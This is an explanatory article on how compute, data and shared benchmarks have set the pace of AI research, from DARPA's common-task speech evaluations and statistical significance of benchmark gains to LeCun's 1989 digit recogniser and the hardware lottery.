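# How hardware, data and benchmarks set the pace of AI research

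## How a new AI method is tested and refined

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly experimental. Most of it now belongs to machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules for a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A method is a way of deriving those rules. It may be the design of a neural network (a large web of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog"), a procedure for adjusting the numbers, or a way of choosing the examples. Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a new method will beat an old one, so they have to build it, run it and measure it, usually many times. How fast they can do this depends on computing power, data, agreed tests and people.

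### The research cycle

A researcher proposes a change to an existing method, implements it in code and trains a model with it. Training is a long calculation in which a computer adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time until its outputs fit a set of examples. The researcher then scores the trained model on examples it has not seen and compares the score with that of the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat. She then revises the idea and starts again. The eight researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described much the same loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They said they came up with hypotheses quickly but took longer to implement them.

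Suppose the baseline labels 90% of photographs correctly and the new method 91%. The comparison is meaningful only if the photographs used for scoring are kept out of training, since a network can memorise what it trained on. The test set is the part of a dataset that researchers reserve for scoring. A benchmark is a fixed task with fixed data and a scoring rule, used to compare methods. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the arrangement as one trick: split the data in two, allow anything on the training part, and rank the models on the test part.

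Researchers can compare methods by their benchmark scores only if everyone uses the same data. The textbook chapter *Datasets* considers an alternative common in other sciences, where a researcher publishes a sampling procedure and other groups collect their own examples. Even very careful attempts to repeat a collection change the mix of items so much that scores from different collections can't be used to compare methods. The ranking of methods changes much less than their scores. A benchmark is therefore mainly useful for ranking methods, and a score such as 91% is by itself a poor guide to how a model will do on other photographs.

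Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, or in hours of use of a given chip. The chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations in parallel and is used to train most neural networks. One GPU running for one hour is a GPU-hour. A large AI company uses compute to train its final models, serve users and try out ideas. Only the compute used to try out ideas, called experiment compute, drives the research cycle.

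### From proposal to mature method

Validation means showing by experiment that a proposed method works better than the alternatives on a task others accept as a test. The validation delay is the time between the proposal and the first convincing result. In practice the standard of proof is a benchmark: *Datasets* calls "state of the art" performance on one the most common way to demonstrate progress, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) speaks of an "iron rule", by which a new algorithm earns its justification largely by beating the best existing result. (Practitioners also talk of a "validation set", a slice of data for tuning a model before the final test. That is a separate use of the word.)

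Elaboration is the work of varying, simplifying and scaling up a validated method, and combining it with others. The elaboration delay is the time from the convincing result to a mature method. Its end is harder to date, because people seldom stop improving a method that works.

The Netflix Prize illustrates how long validation can take. From October 2006 to September 2009 Netflix, then a film-rental company, offered one million dollars for better predictions of how its subscribers would rate films, and released about 100 million ratings. The contest made matrix factorization well known. This technique describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. *Datasets* recounts that researchers had proposed it for text search by 1990 and for film recommendation by 1998. At the time, nobody could tell that it outperformed the usual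 approach, which predicted a rating from those of similar viewers or similar films. The contest's clear leaderboard and credible data helped establish that it did, at least eight years after researchers had proposed it for films.

Netflix's contest also gave people a reason to keep refining their methods. By its end, 5,169 teams had sent in 44,014 submissions, which Netflix scored against ratings it had kept secret. But we can't isolate the effect of the test in this case, because the contest brought a large dataset, a prize and many entrants at once, and computers had improved since 1998.

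### How many trials a group can run

A very simple model captures part of what sets the pace. Let $N$ be the number of researchers, $r$ the number of trials each can set up in a month, $C$ the month's compute budget and $c$ the compute that one trial takes. Then

$$\text{trials per month} = \min\left(N \times r,\ \frac{C}{c}\right)$$

and the smaller of the two terms decides. Take ten researchers who can each set up eight trials a month, a budget of 2,000 GPU-hours (slightly less than three GPUs running day and night) and a cost of 50 GPU-hours per trial. The people could set up 80 trials. The compute covers 2,000 / 50 = 40, so the group runs 40.

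With five more researchers, the group could set up 120 trials a month, but it would still run only 40 because it lacks the compute for more. Halving the compute per trial to 25 GPU-hours, or doubling the compute budget, would raise the pace to 80. That is the most the current staff can set up, so reducing the compute per trial further would help only if the group also hired more researchers or found a quicker way to set up trials.

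Some research groups are short of people, and others are short of compute. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more promising directions in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) than researchers to pursue them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which is based on interviews with AI researchers, lists compute for large experiments among the likely bottlenecks. The hard minimum, in which only the scarcer input limits progress, is a simplification. Economists often assume that people and compute can partly replace each other, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate how far they can.

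The time needed to test a method is the number of trials it requires divided by the number a group can run each month. If a method needs 200 trials before it gives a convincing result, a group that runs 40 a month needs five months, and a group that runs 80 needs two and a half. If each trial uses 10,000 GPU-hours, a group with 2,000 GPU-hours a month completes one trial every five months, and 200 trials would take more than eighty years. Nobody carries out such a programme, so testing has to wait until computing gets cheaper or someone finds a smaller experiment that tests the same thing.

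A small experiment is useful only if its result also holds at full scale. Forethought reports that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, so a group that tests only small models would discard them.

The formula also leaves out waiting time. A trial that needs 50 GPU-hours takes about two days on a single GPU. If each revision depends on the previous result, a group can test only about 14 revisions in a month, however many other trials it runs at the same time. Spreading each trial over eight GPUs would cut the wait to a little over six hours, if the calculation can be split without losing efficiency. Two groups that run the same number of trials per month can therefore differ a lot in how far they get with any one idea.

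### How much data a verdict needs

A trial's score has some error, so whether a method that scores 91% is really better than one that scores 90% depends on how many items the test contains.

The usual approach, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for language models, treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger stock of possible items. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ items correctly, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between its measured accuracy and its accuracy on the whole stock, is

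$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points on a 10,000-item test and 1.3 points on a 500-item test. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the interval around the baseline's 90% runs from 89.4% to 90.6% on the large test and from 87.4% to 92.6% on the small one.

Comparing two methods involves two such errors. When the methods answer different items, one may have drawn easier items, and the standard error of the gap between their scores is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$, about 1.4 times that of a single score. When both answer the same items, an unusually hard item tends to hurt both, and that part of the luck cancels out. The gap then depends only on the items that exactly one method gets right. If two methods were each 90% accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, these would make up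 18% of the items. Real models' mistakes overlap more than that. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that, as a rule of thumb on many tests, the standard error of the gap on shared items is about as large as that of one score. At 90% accuracy, that corresponds to exactly one model being right on about 9% of the items.

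The table applies these formulas to two methods near 90%, assuming Wang's rule carries over. The last two columns give the smallest gap that counts as significant at the usual 5% level.

| Items in the test | Standard error of one score (points) | Gap needed, different items (points) | Gap needed, same items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

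The one-point gain shows up clearly on 10,000 items. On 500 it amounts to five photographs, well within the range of luck.

A method whose true advantage exactly equals one of these thresholds will clear it only about half the time. To have an 80% chance, its advantage must be about 2.8 standard errors of the gap. When both methods are tested on the same items, that means 0.8 points with 10,000 items and 3.8 points with 500. Miller uses the same calculation to work out how many items a test needs. Detecting a three-point difference takes 969 under assumptions he considers reasonable, so he advises that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of items needed. By the same arithmetic, detecting a half-point gain at 90% accuracy takes about 28,000 items.

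The size of a test matters most when researchers are refining a method, because many of the gains are small. On a 500-item test, they can't reliably tell a refinement that adds half a percentage point from one that adds nothing, so they keep or drop changes partly by chance. Anyone who then builds on a false gain loses more months.

More compute can partly make up for a small test set. Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and averaging over repeated answers removes the error this causes. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has just 164 problems. For two models scoring near 50% on it, Wang calculates that a gap must reach 11 points to be significant if the models are scored separately, 8 if they are compared problem by problem, and 2 to 4 if repeated answers are also averaged. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026)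 study another remedy, cross-validation. They split the data into training and test parts many times, retrain on each split, and average the scores. With 20 splits, their experiments on real data reached the precision of a test set up to about 11 times larger.

This requires 20 training runs instead of one. In the example above, each trial would then take 1,000 GPU-hours, and the group could run only two trials a month, down from 40.

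Small tests are common. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, contain fewer than 1,000 samples. They also mention a contest to classify images of tissue in which the leading entries were statistically indistinguishable. According to *Datasets*, researchers rarely run the statistical tests that would show whether one model really beats another. The chapter cites a 2021 paper in which Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues argue that many claimed records in language and vision research fail such tests.

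### What each input does, and what the model omits

Compute sets $C$ and allows the repeated runs that make an uncertain score more reliable. Training examples determine what a method can learn, and test items determine how small an improvement researchers can detect. Researchers supply $N \times r$, and better software raises $r$ without any new hires.

Benchmarks affect several terms. The choice of task largely determines $c$. A ready-made scoring rule raises $r$ because each group doesn't have to design its own test. If the baseline's score is published, other groups don't have to run the baseline again, although the score alone allows only the weaker comparison in the table's third column. Researchers need the baseline's answer to each item for the stronger comparison.

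The formula counts every trial equally, however good the idea behind it. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent, a program that writes and runs code on its own, experiment for two days on the training of a small language model. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training, or one for every 35 experiments. Together, these changes made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster. A researcher with better judgement might have found the same 20 in far fewer attempts. That judgement would matter much more on a large model, where 700 attempts would be too expensive.

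*TasteVal* (2026) tries to measure such "research taste" in AI agents as a compute multiplier, the factor by which better choices increase what the same compute can achieve. In one experiment, the agent had to keep thinking while its trials ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed the conditions under which it would stop a trial early. This agent was an estimated 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the estimate is right, the 40 monthly trials in the example would be worth about 55.

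## Shared tests in speech and language research, 1966–2000

Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation organised their work around shared test sets years before most of AI did, largely because their funders had backed projects on promises that nobody could check.

### Why the money stopped

Machine translation had its first public demonstration in 1954, and a boom followed. After reviewing the research for its government sponsors, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, reported in 1966 that human translators were faster, cheaper and more accurate. *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing* (Church and Rau, 1995) cites this episode as a warning against excessive optimism.

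The statistician David Donoho retells the linguist Mark Liberman's account of the episode in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). Pierce thought translation research was prone to "glamor and deceit". One of his targets was work based on Noam Chomsky's theories of language, which many researchers were in awe of. Pierce wanted to know how well the resulting systems translated. In this account, his review reduced American research on machine translation to almost nothing for decades.

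In 1969 Pierce turned to speech in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". He complained that researchers built elaborate recognisers without running experiments from which anyone could learn something definite. In *Emerging trends*, Kenneth Church (2017) blames Pierce's criticisms in the ALPAC report and the letter for the funding winter that followed in both fields.

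Overselling returned with the next boom. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes how AI researchers around 1980 kept their grants going by declaring the problems solved at the end of each round and proposing something more ambitious. When Church was preparing a 1988 paper on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), colleagues told him that the field had already solved tagging and every other problem in syntax. They advised him to pick a topic on which nobody had yet claimed success. He presented his tagger anyway, and the audience was glad to see something that worked and could stand up to a credible evaluation.

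### Wayne's programme

By the mid-1980s many agencies hesitated to fund AI research. According to *Datasets*, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US Department of Defense's research agency, DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation to overcome this reluctance. He enlisted the national standards body, called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) since 1988, to prepare shared speech data, and he graded his programme by how well the teams' systems recognised the speech.

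Church argues that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. This is the judgement of a participant who admires Wayne, but the sequence of events fits it. Koch and Peterson, who argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that benchmarking later narrowed AI research, also trace the change to frustrated funders. They date the "benchmarking era" from 1987 and note that the government chose tasks of military and commercial interest.

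The standards body worked out its test procedure with the groups it was going to test. In the summer of 1986, its staff discussed the plans with Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and three companies, BBN, Dragon Systems and Texas Instruments. The staff presented an outline to DARPA's researchers that autumn and scheduled the first tests for the months before a meeting in March 1987.

### How a common task works

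In the common task method, all entrants train their systems on shared data and are scored in the same way on a withheld test set. Liberman, in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, credits DARPA with inventing the method to overcome obstacles in translation and speech recognition. Donoho calls it the "common task framework" and the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

A round starts with the release of training data. One early collection was TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and MIT. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already divided into training and test parts.

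The organisers keep other data back for the test. In Donoho's general description, entrants hand their finished system to a referee, who runs it on data they never see. In the DARPA speech tests, NIST instead sent the test recordings to the teams, so each set stayed secret only until the day of its test, and the organisers had to find new recordings for later rounds. For the June 1988 test, they picked material that nobody had used before.

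Scoring is automatic. A program lines up the system's output with the reference, a careful human transcript, and counts the mistakes. The word error rate (WER) is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of substitutions (wrong words in place of right ones), $D$ the number of deletions (words the system left out), $I$ the number of insertions (words it added) and $N$ the number of words in the reference. A system that makes 6 substitutions, 3 deletions and 2 insertions on a 100-word passage has a word error rate of 11 / 100 = 11%.

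One of the TIMIT sentences is "This was easy for us". A recogniser that returns "This is easy for for us" has made one substitution and one insertion in five words, an error rate of 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can add any number of words. The scoring software also needed a table of homophones, such as "two" and "too".

NIST gave the teams this software along with the recordings, so they could compute the official measure on practice data whenever they liked. *Datasets* quotes Church recalling that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon scoring themselves every hour. Taken literally, that is about 2,000 practice scores in a working year, compared with two official ones. Church calls this "hill climbing", which means making a small change, keeping it if the score improves, and repeating. Scoring this often is possible only if the computer can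 process the practice data in less than an hour.

A round ends with a workshop where entrants explain their methods, which lets other teams copy ideas they could not learn from the scores alone. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, credits frequent meetings, along with shared data and shared evaluations, with helping to build large research communities across organisations and countries. DARPA also got results from teams whose research it did not fund. *Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, which reports the tests of late 1993 (DARPA was then called ARPA), mentions "volunteers", including participants from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

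### Error rates on successive tasks

The first main task was Resource Management. *Benchmark tests for DARPA resource management database performance evaluations* (Pallett, 1989) describes it as a database for continuous speech with a vocabulary of nominally 1,000 words. DARPA's teams worked on it for several years, along with a task about air travel information. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) reports the first trial of a much larger task based on the *Wall Street Journal*. By the following winter, the teams were recognising passages from the newspaper with vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words.

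Programme managers changed the task deliberately, generally moving on to a harder one once researchers had made substantial progress, as Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus explain in *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*. Recordings of newspaper text read aloud had served as a well-controlled test, but they lacked hesitant speech, telephone lines, background noise and music. Because the tasks kept getting harder, scores from different tasks can't be joined into a single curve. The error rate could stay flat across a change of task even if the systems had improved a lot.

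The trend is easier to follow within one task. NIST's broadcast news results show how far the lowest error rate fell in three years.

| Year | Test material | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Pilot study on one radio business programme | 27% |
| 1997 | Broadcast news | 16.2% |
| 1998 | Broadcast news | 13.5% |
| 1998 | Broadcast news, processing limited to under 10 times real time | 16.1% |

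Donoho reports Liberman's observation that error rates on common tasks fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. An error rate that halves in three years falls by about 21% a year. Starting from 27% in 1995, that rate predicts 17.0% for 1997, close to the best team's 16.2%. However, three data points are too few to confirm this pattern, and the 1995 figure comes from a single programme. The teams also had more training data over time, so better methods account for only part of the fall.

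The table's last row, from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998), shows what compute contributed. The best unrestricted system, from IBM, took about 2,000 times real time (the length of the recording), so a single machine would have needed 250 days to process the three hours of test recordings. Systems in the restricted category were limited to 10 times real time, or 30 hours for the same job. The best of them made only 19% more errors than IBM's system (16.1% against 13.5%) and matched the previous year's best result, which had no time limit. Faster machines may account for some of that improvement, because the rule limited hours and not operations. For anyone refining a recogniser, the shorter running time matters far more than the additional errors.

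Machines with low error rates on these tests were still far worse than people at recognizing speech. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the two on six collections of speech and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on clear recordings of speech read aloud in quiet surroundings. Church and Hestness cite Jack Godfrey, one of the creators of the 1992 speech collection Switchboard, who saw a large gap between systems' results in academic contests and their performance on the tasks that government and industry wanted done. Switchboard long served as a standard test, and by 2019 several companies had reported error rates on it within the range of disagreement between human transcribers. Church and Hestness doubted that this made the machines as good as people, because computers make mistakes that no person would make.

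### From hand-written rules to statistics

Most speech and translation systems of the 1960s and 1970s relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. They worked to some extent, but they were expensive to build and failed when the setting changed even modestly. Statistical systems estimate probabilities from examples instead. Given a recording $A$, a statistical recogniser looks for the word sequence $W$ that makes the following product as large as possible:

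$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} \; P(A \mid W) \times P(W)$$

The first factor, the acoustic model, gives the probability that someone saying $W$ would produce this sound. The second, the language model, gives the probability that anyone would say $W$. The language model makes "recognise speech" a better guess than "wreck a nice beach", which sounds much the same. The usual acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly pieces of speech sounds. It learns from transcribed recordings how likely each state is to follow another and what sound each state tends to produce.

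This approach suited the common task method well. Teams could estimate their probabilities from the shared training data, and the test measured how good those estimates were. A team without a phonetics expert could compete with teams that had several.

A group at IBM that included Peter Brown and Robert Mercer made the breakthrough in translation. Donoho says their key resource was a digital copy of the Canadian Hansards, government records in both English and French. Their program could learn from these which words and phrases tend to correspond. By the late 1980s, in his account, DARPA had agreed to run translation research as a common task as well, with NIST as the referee.

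Statistical methods owed their rise to data and computers as well as to shared tests. The tests changed how an outsider could win an argument. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to give high marks to papers from their own school of thought and low marks to others. In information retrieval (the study of search), where researchers had promoted shared tasks since the 1960s, a paper with good results got good marks whichever school it came from. Computational linguistics later moved the same way, and evaluation sections, which were unusual in its papers in the early 1990s, were standard ten years later. Eugene Charniak, a leading researcher in the field, once opened a lecture with a timeline of his career that had an "S" for statistics in the middle, and then discussed only the second half.

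It is harder to establish how fast a winning technique spread from one team to the next, but the 1998 broadcast news results offer indirect evidence. Although IBM had the lowest error rate, NIST's significance tests found no reliable difference between its system and those of Cambridge University and LIMSI, a French national laboratory. Such similar results from groups in three countries would be expected if good ideas spread within a round or two, though the groups could also have achieved them in different ways.

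### The method spreads

Shared tests need a steady supply of data, which is too expensive for most research groups to collect. The Linguistic Data Consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania, took over much of this work for speech and language. For the broadcast news tests, it negotiated the rights to a large body of radio and television recordings and distributed them to researchers.

Machine learning researchers also gained shared tests, though less formal ones. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online that became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Pat Langley, quoted in *Datasets*, recalls that researchers adopted it rapidly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier findings on the same tasks. Most of its datasets had only a few hundred or a few thousand items. Nobody withheld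 a test set or refereed the results, so these comparisons lacked the protection of a blind test.

Search was harder to test, because a query can have many right answers and no one can read a whole collection to find them all. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST runs, the systems search first, and human judges then assess only the documents that at least one system has returned. This keeps the work manageable, but a relevant document that every system missed is not counted.

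TREC also used the broadcast news recordings for a new purpose, testing search. In 1998 its participants searched about 100 hours of them for stories that answered 23 queries, using transcripts from speech recognisers. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the relevant stories come near the top of the list. A group at the University of Massachusetts scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with a recogniser's error-ridden ones, a loss of only about a tenth. This result, which word error rate alone could not have shown, meant that developers could build a search engine for news without waiting for near-perfect speech recognition.

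NIST's speech group later ran tests in speaker recognition and language recognition from 1996 and in machine translation from 2001. Donoho argues that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that have applied the common task method systematically. This pattern doesn't prove that the method caused the success. Organisers can only set up such a contest where a computer can score the answers and someone can collect enough examples, and machine learning works best under those conditions anyway. Computers also became far cheaper over the same decades.

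### The objection that new ideas start out worse

Hill climbing only steps upwards, so it stops at the top of the nearest hill even if there is a mountain across the valley. In a conference paper, Hervé Bourlard (1995) criticised speech recognition research for this weakness, and Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) followed it with a journal paper under the same title, *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*.

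According to Bourlard, researchers had spent years adjusting every component of the leading systems to work with all the others. The systems had reached what he calls a local minimum, where any small change raised the error rate. A sufficiently new approach lacks that tuning and will almost certainly raise the error rate at first. If researchers pursue only what lowers it, they will drop the approach before anyone has had time to make it competitive, which delays its development.

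An example with invented numbers shows how long a new method could take to overtake an established one. Suppose the established method has an error rate of 10% that falls by a tenth each year, while the new method's starts at 15% and falls by a quarter each year. After two years, the old method is at 8.1% and the new one at 8.4%. Six months later, the old method is at 7.7% and the new one at 7.3%. If official tests take place every six months, starting on the day the new method is proposed, it loses the first five and wins the sixth. A sponsor who stops funding the losing team after two or three tests will never learn that its method would have won.

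Bourlard gave examples from speech research, including work on combining the acoustic and language models and on using timing information. In one of them, the error rate rose to 130%. Some of these efforts had already improved recognition, while others were still making it worse. The successes show that ideas that raise the error rate at first can later lower it, but not how often this happens, because nobody had counted the ideas that never did. A sponsor who sees a 130% error rate can't tell in advance whether the idea will eventually improve recognition.

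Defenders of shared tests mostly answer critics by arguing that the alternative was worse. Church and Hestness remember the debates before evaluation as "content-free", with personalities counting for more than facts. A new idea had no better chance then, unless its author belonged to the right school. But they concede part of the criticism, because they see a risk of "mindless metrics", with publication depending on numbers and hardly at all on insight. If Church is right that funders would have paid for nothing else, researchers without shared tests would also have had fewer resources for unconventional ideas, and perhaps none.

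Another defence draws on Liberman's experience, also reported by Donoho, that progress comes from many small improvements and that a 1% gain can be worth celebrating. If so, a method that reliably detects small gains will do well most of the time, even if it occasionally misses a large one. Bourlard could reply that a field that celebrates 1% gains will naturally produce many of them.

A high error rate does not by itself stop researchers from continuing, and the volunteers in the DARPA tests had no DARPA contract to lose. But it can stop them when grants and publications depend on beating the best existing result. DARPA often changed the task, which may also have helped newcomers, because each change made some of the older systems' careful tuning useless.

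Nelson Morgan, who wrote the 1996 paper with two others, found a way to work within the contest. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, describes a recogniser for DARPA's broadcast news task that paired hidden Markov models with a neural network. The team also tried a new way of representing sound, and instead of replacing the conventional representation they combined the probabilities from the two. Such a combination can beat the established system even when the new part alone would do worse, provided the two make different mistakes. The team also studied how the size of the neural network and the amount of training data affected each other.

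## Neural networks before adequate hardware and data, 1986–2009

Neural networks were very popular in the early 1990s but out of favour by the end of the decade. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) recall in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Yet researchers had already published most of the basic methods that made neural networks dominant in the 2010s. The usual explanations for the delay are that computers were too slow, datasets were too small and some techniques were still missing.

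### Three methods that had to wait

Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, is a way of calculating how to correct a network. After the network produces an output, the computer measures the error $E$ and works backwards from the last layer to the first. For each adjustable number, or weight, it calculates how much $E$ would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

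$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Networks with many layers were hard to train this way. The correction for an early layer is roughly a product of factors, one for each later layer, so it shrinks quickly when the factors are below one. If each layer passes back a quarter of the correction it receives, only 1/65,536 is left after eight layers.

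A convolutional network uses the same weights to detect a small pattern, such as an edge, at every position in an image. It therefore needs far fewer weights than a network with separate weights for each position. Researchers combined this design with backpropagation in 1989.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and feed their own earlier results back in. Each step acts like another layer, so corrections vanish over long sequences too. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reduces the problem with memory cells that can carry a value across many steps almost unchanged. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Deep Learning*, dates many of the ideas behind modern neural networks to his own group's work in Munich in 1990 and 1991. He has a stake in that claim, but LSTM itself was published well over a decade before it was widely used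 in speech recognition and translation.

### LeCun's digit recogniser

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a practical task, reading handwritten digits from US mail. Their data were 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They trained on 7,291 and tested on the other 2,007. Each digit was a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels.

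The network's first layer has 12 detectors, each a 5-by-5 grid of weights, and applies each one at 64 positions to produce 768 outputs. Because a detector uses the same weights at every position, the layer has 19,968 connections but only 1,068 parameters (the numbers the network learns). The whole network has 64,660 connections and 9,760 parameters.

It misread 5.0% of the test digits, or 102 of them. An ordinary network with one layer of 40 units between input and output, which had slightly more parameters, misread 8.1%.

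LeCun and colleagues trained their network in 23 passes through the data, which took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. They wrote "only" three days because a smaller speech network had recently taken another researcher 18 days on a mini-supercomputer. One workstation could run about ten such three-day trials a month.

The same group soon built a second network with about a quarter as many parameters. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, describes training it on both printed and handwritten digits, which also took about three days. All its test errors were on handwritten digits, and the published error rate implies about 92 mistakes on 2,007 of them, compared with 102 for the first network. A difference of ten could easily be luck, so a test of this size could not show whether the redesign had improved accuracy.

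Convolutional networks did find commercial use. In *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio describe a system built around them that was reading millions of cheques. The method had therefore been shown to work on one narrow task while most of the field was turning to others, such as support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin.

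### The same network with 33 more years of research

In March 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network to see how much it would have improved with later knowledge. His post appeared in the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapts it as an exercise for students. The original digits appear to be lost, so Karpathy used some from MNIST, a later collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. Training took 90 seconds on his laptop, about 3,000 times faster than the three days it had taken on the Sun.

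He first added modern techniques one after another, then gave the original 1989 method more data, and finally combined the two changes.

| Version | Training digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Published result, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Adding a modern measure of error | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Adding a modern way of choosing step sizes | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Adding copies of the digits shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
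| Adding dropout and ReLU units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 method with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the techniques with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Dropout randomly switches off units during training so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. ReLU units pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Karpathy found that switching to ReLU alone did little, so he attributes most of that step's improvement to dropout.

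The techniques alone cut the error by 61%, and the extra data alone cut it by a third. Together they cut it by 69%, much less than if each had kept its full effect. Their effects overlap because both mainly stop the network from memorising its training digits. The final improvement, from 1.59% to 1.25%, is about seven test digits and may be due to chance. Karpathy also scored every change on the same test digits, which could make the later results look better than they are.

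More compute alone contributed little, since running the reconstruction for more passes did not substantially help. However, the other two improvements, in technique and data, both use compute. Training with all the techniques takes almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the Sun workstation. The run with 50,000 digits made 100 passes and so processed five million images, about 30 times as many as in 1989. It would have taken three months at the Sun's speed.

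The search for improvements would also have been slower. The reconstruction and the four steps after it add up to 209 passes through the data, which would take roughly 14 minutes on the laptop and 27 days on the Sun. These figures exclude failed experiments. Karpathy also knew in advance which techniques had worked for others, whereas a researcher in 1989 would have had to discover them.

Karpathy soon ran out of easy gains. He expected further gains to require a larger network, and thought that in 1989 he would eventually have got stuck without a bigger computer. Several well-known later techniques help only in much larger networks, so a researcher limited to 9,760 parameters could not have noticed their value.

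### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) gives a general account of such delays. She uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that does not suit them may lose, and researchers then tend to take its failure as evidence against the idea.

Her earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a programmable mechanical computer. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. About a century later, others rediscovered its main principles and had the electronics to show that they worked. But Babbage's problem was apparent at the time, so this is a better example of delay than of misjudgement.

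Neural networks fit the second half of Hooker's argument better. She traces backpropagation to 1963 and counts three decades between when most of the necessary methods existed and when they were widely accepted. She blames the delay largely on the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer. A CPU is good at long sequences of varied instructions, but it fetches data from memory through a narrow channel, and a neural network does very simple arithmetic on a great deal of data. By the early 1980s, researchers had pointed out that such networks needed hardware that did many calculations at once.

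Several groups built special machines, but these had trouble competing with ordinary chips, which were steadily improving. If CPUs double in speed every two years, a special chip that would be four times as fast as a CPU when its design begins is only 1.4 times as fast after three years of development, and a year later it has no lead at all. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Few sponsors would pay for that without a consumer market. The company behind the Connection Machine, a parallel computer of 1985, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ended.

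Hooker describes a similar lottery in software. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used Lisp and Prolog, which suited systems of logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in these languages, and good tools became common only in the 2000s. LeCun's group, however, had its own simulator by 1988 and used it to program the digit recogniser in Lisp. Lush, one of the tools that Hooker credits with improving matters in 2002, is a later version of that simulator, so in this case the software took more than ten years to spread.

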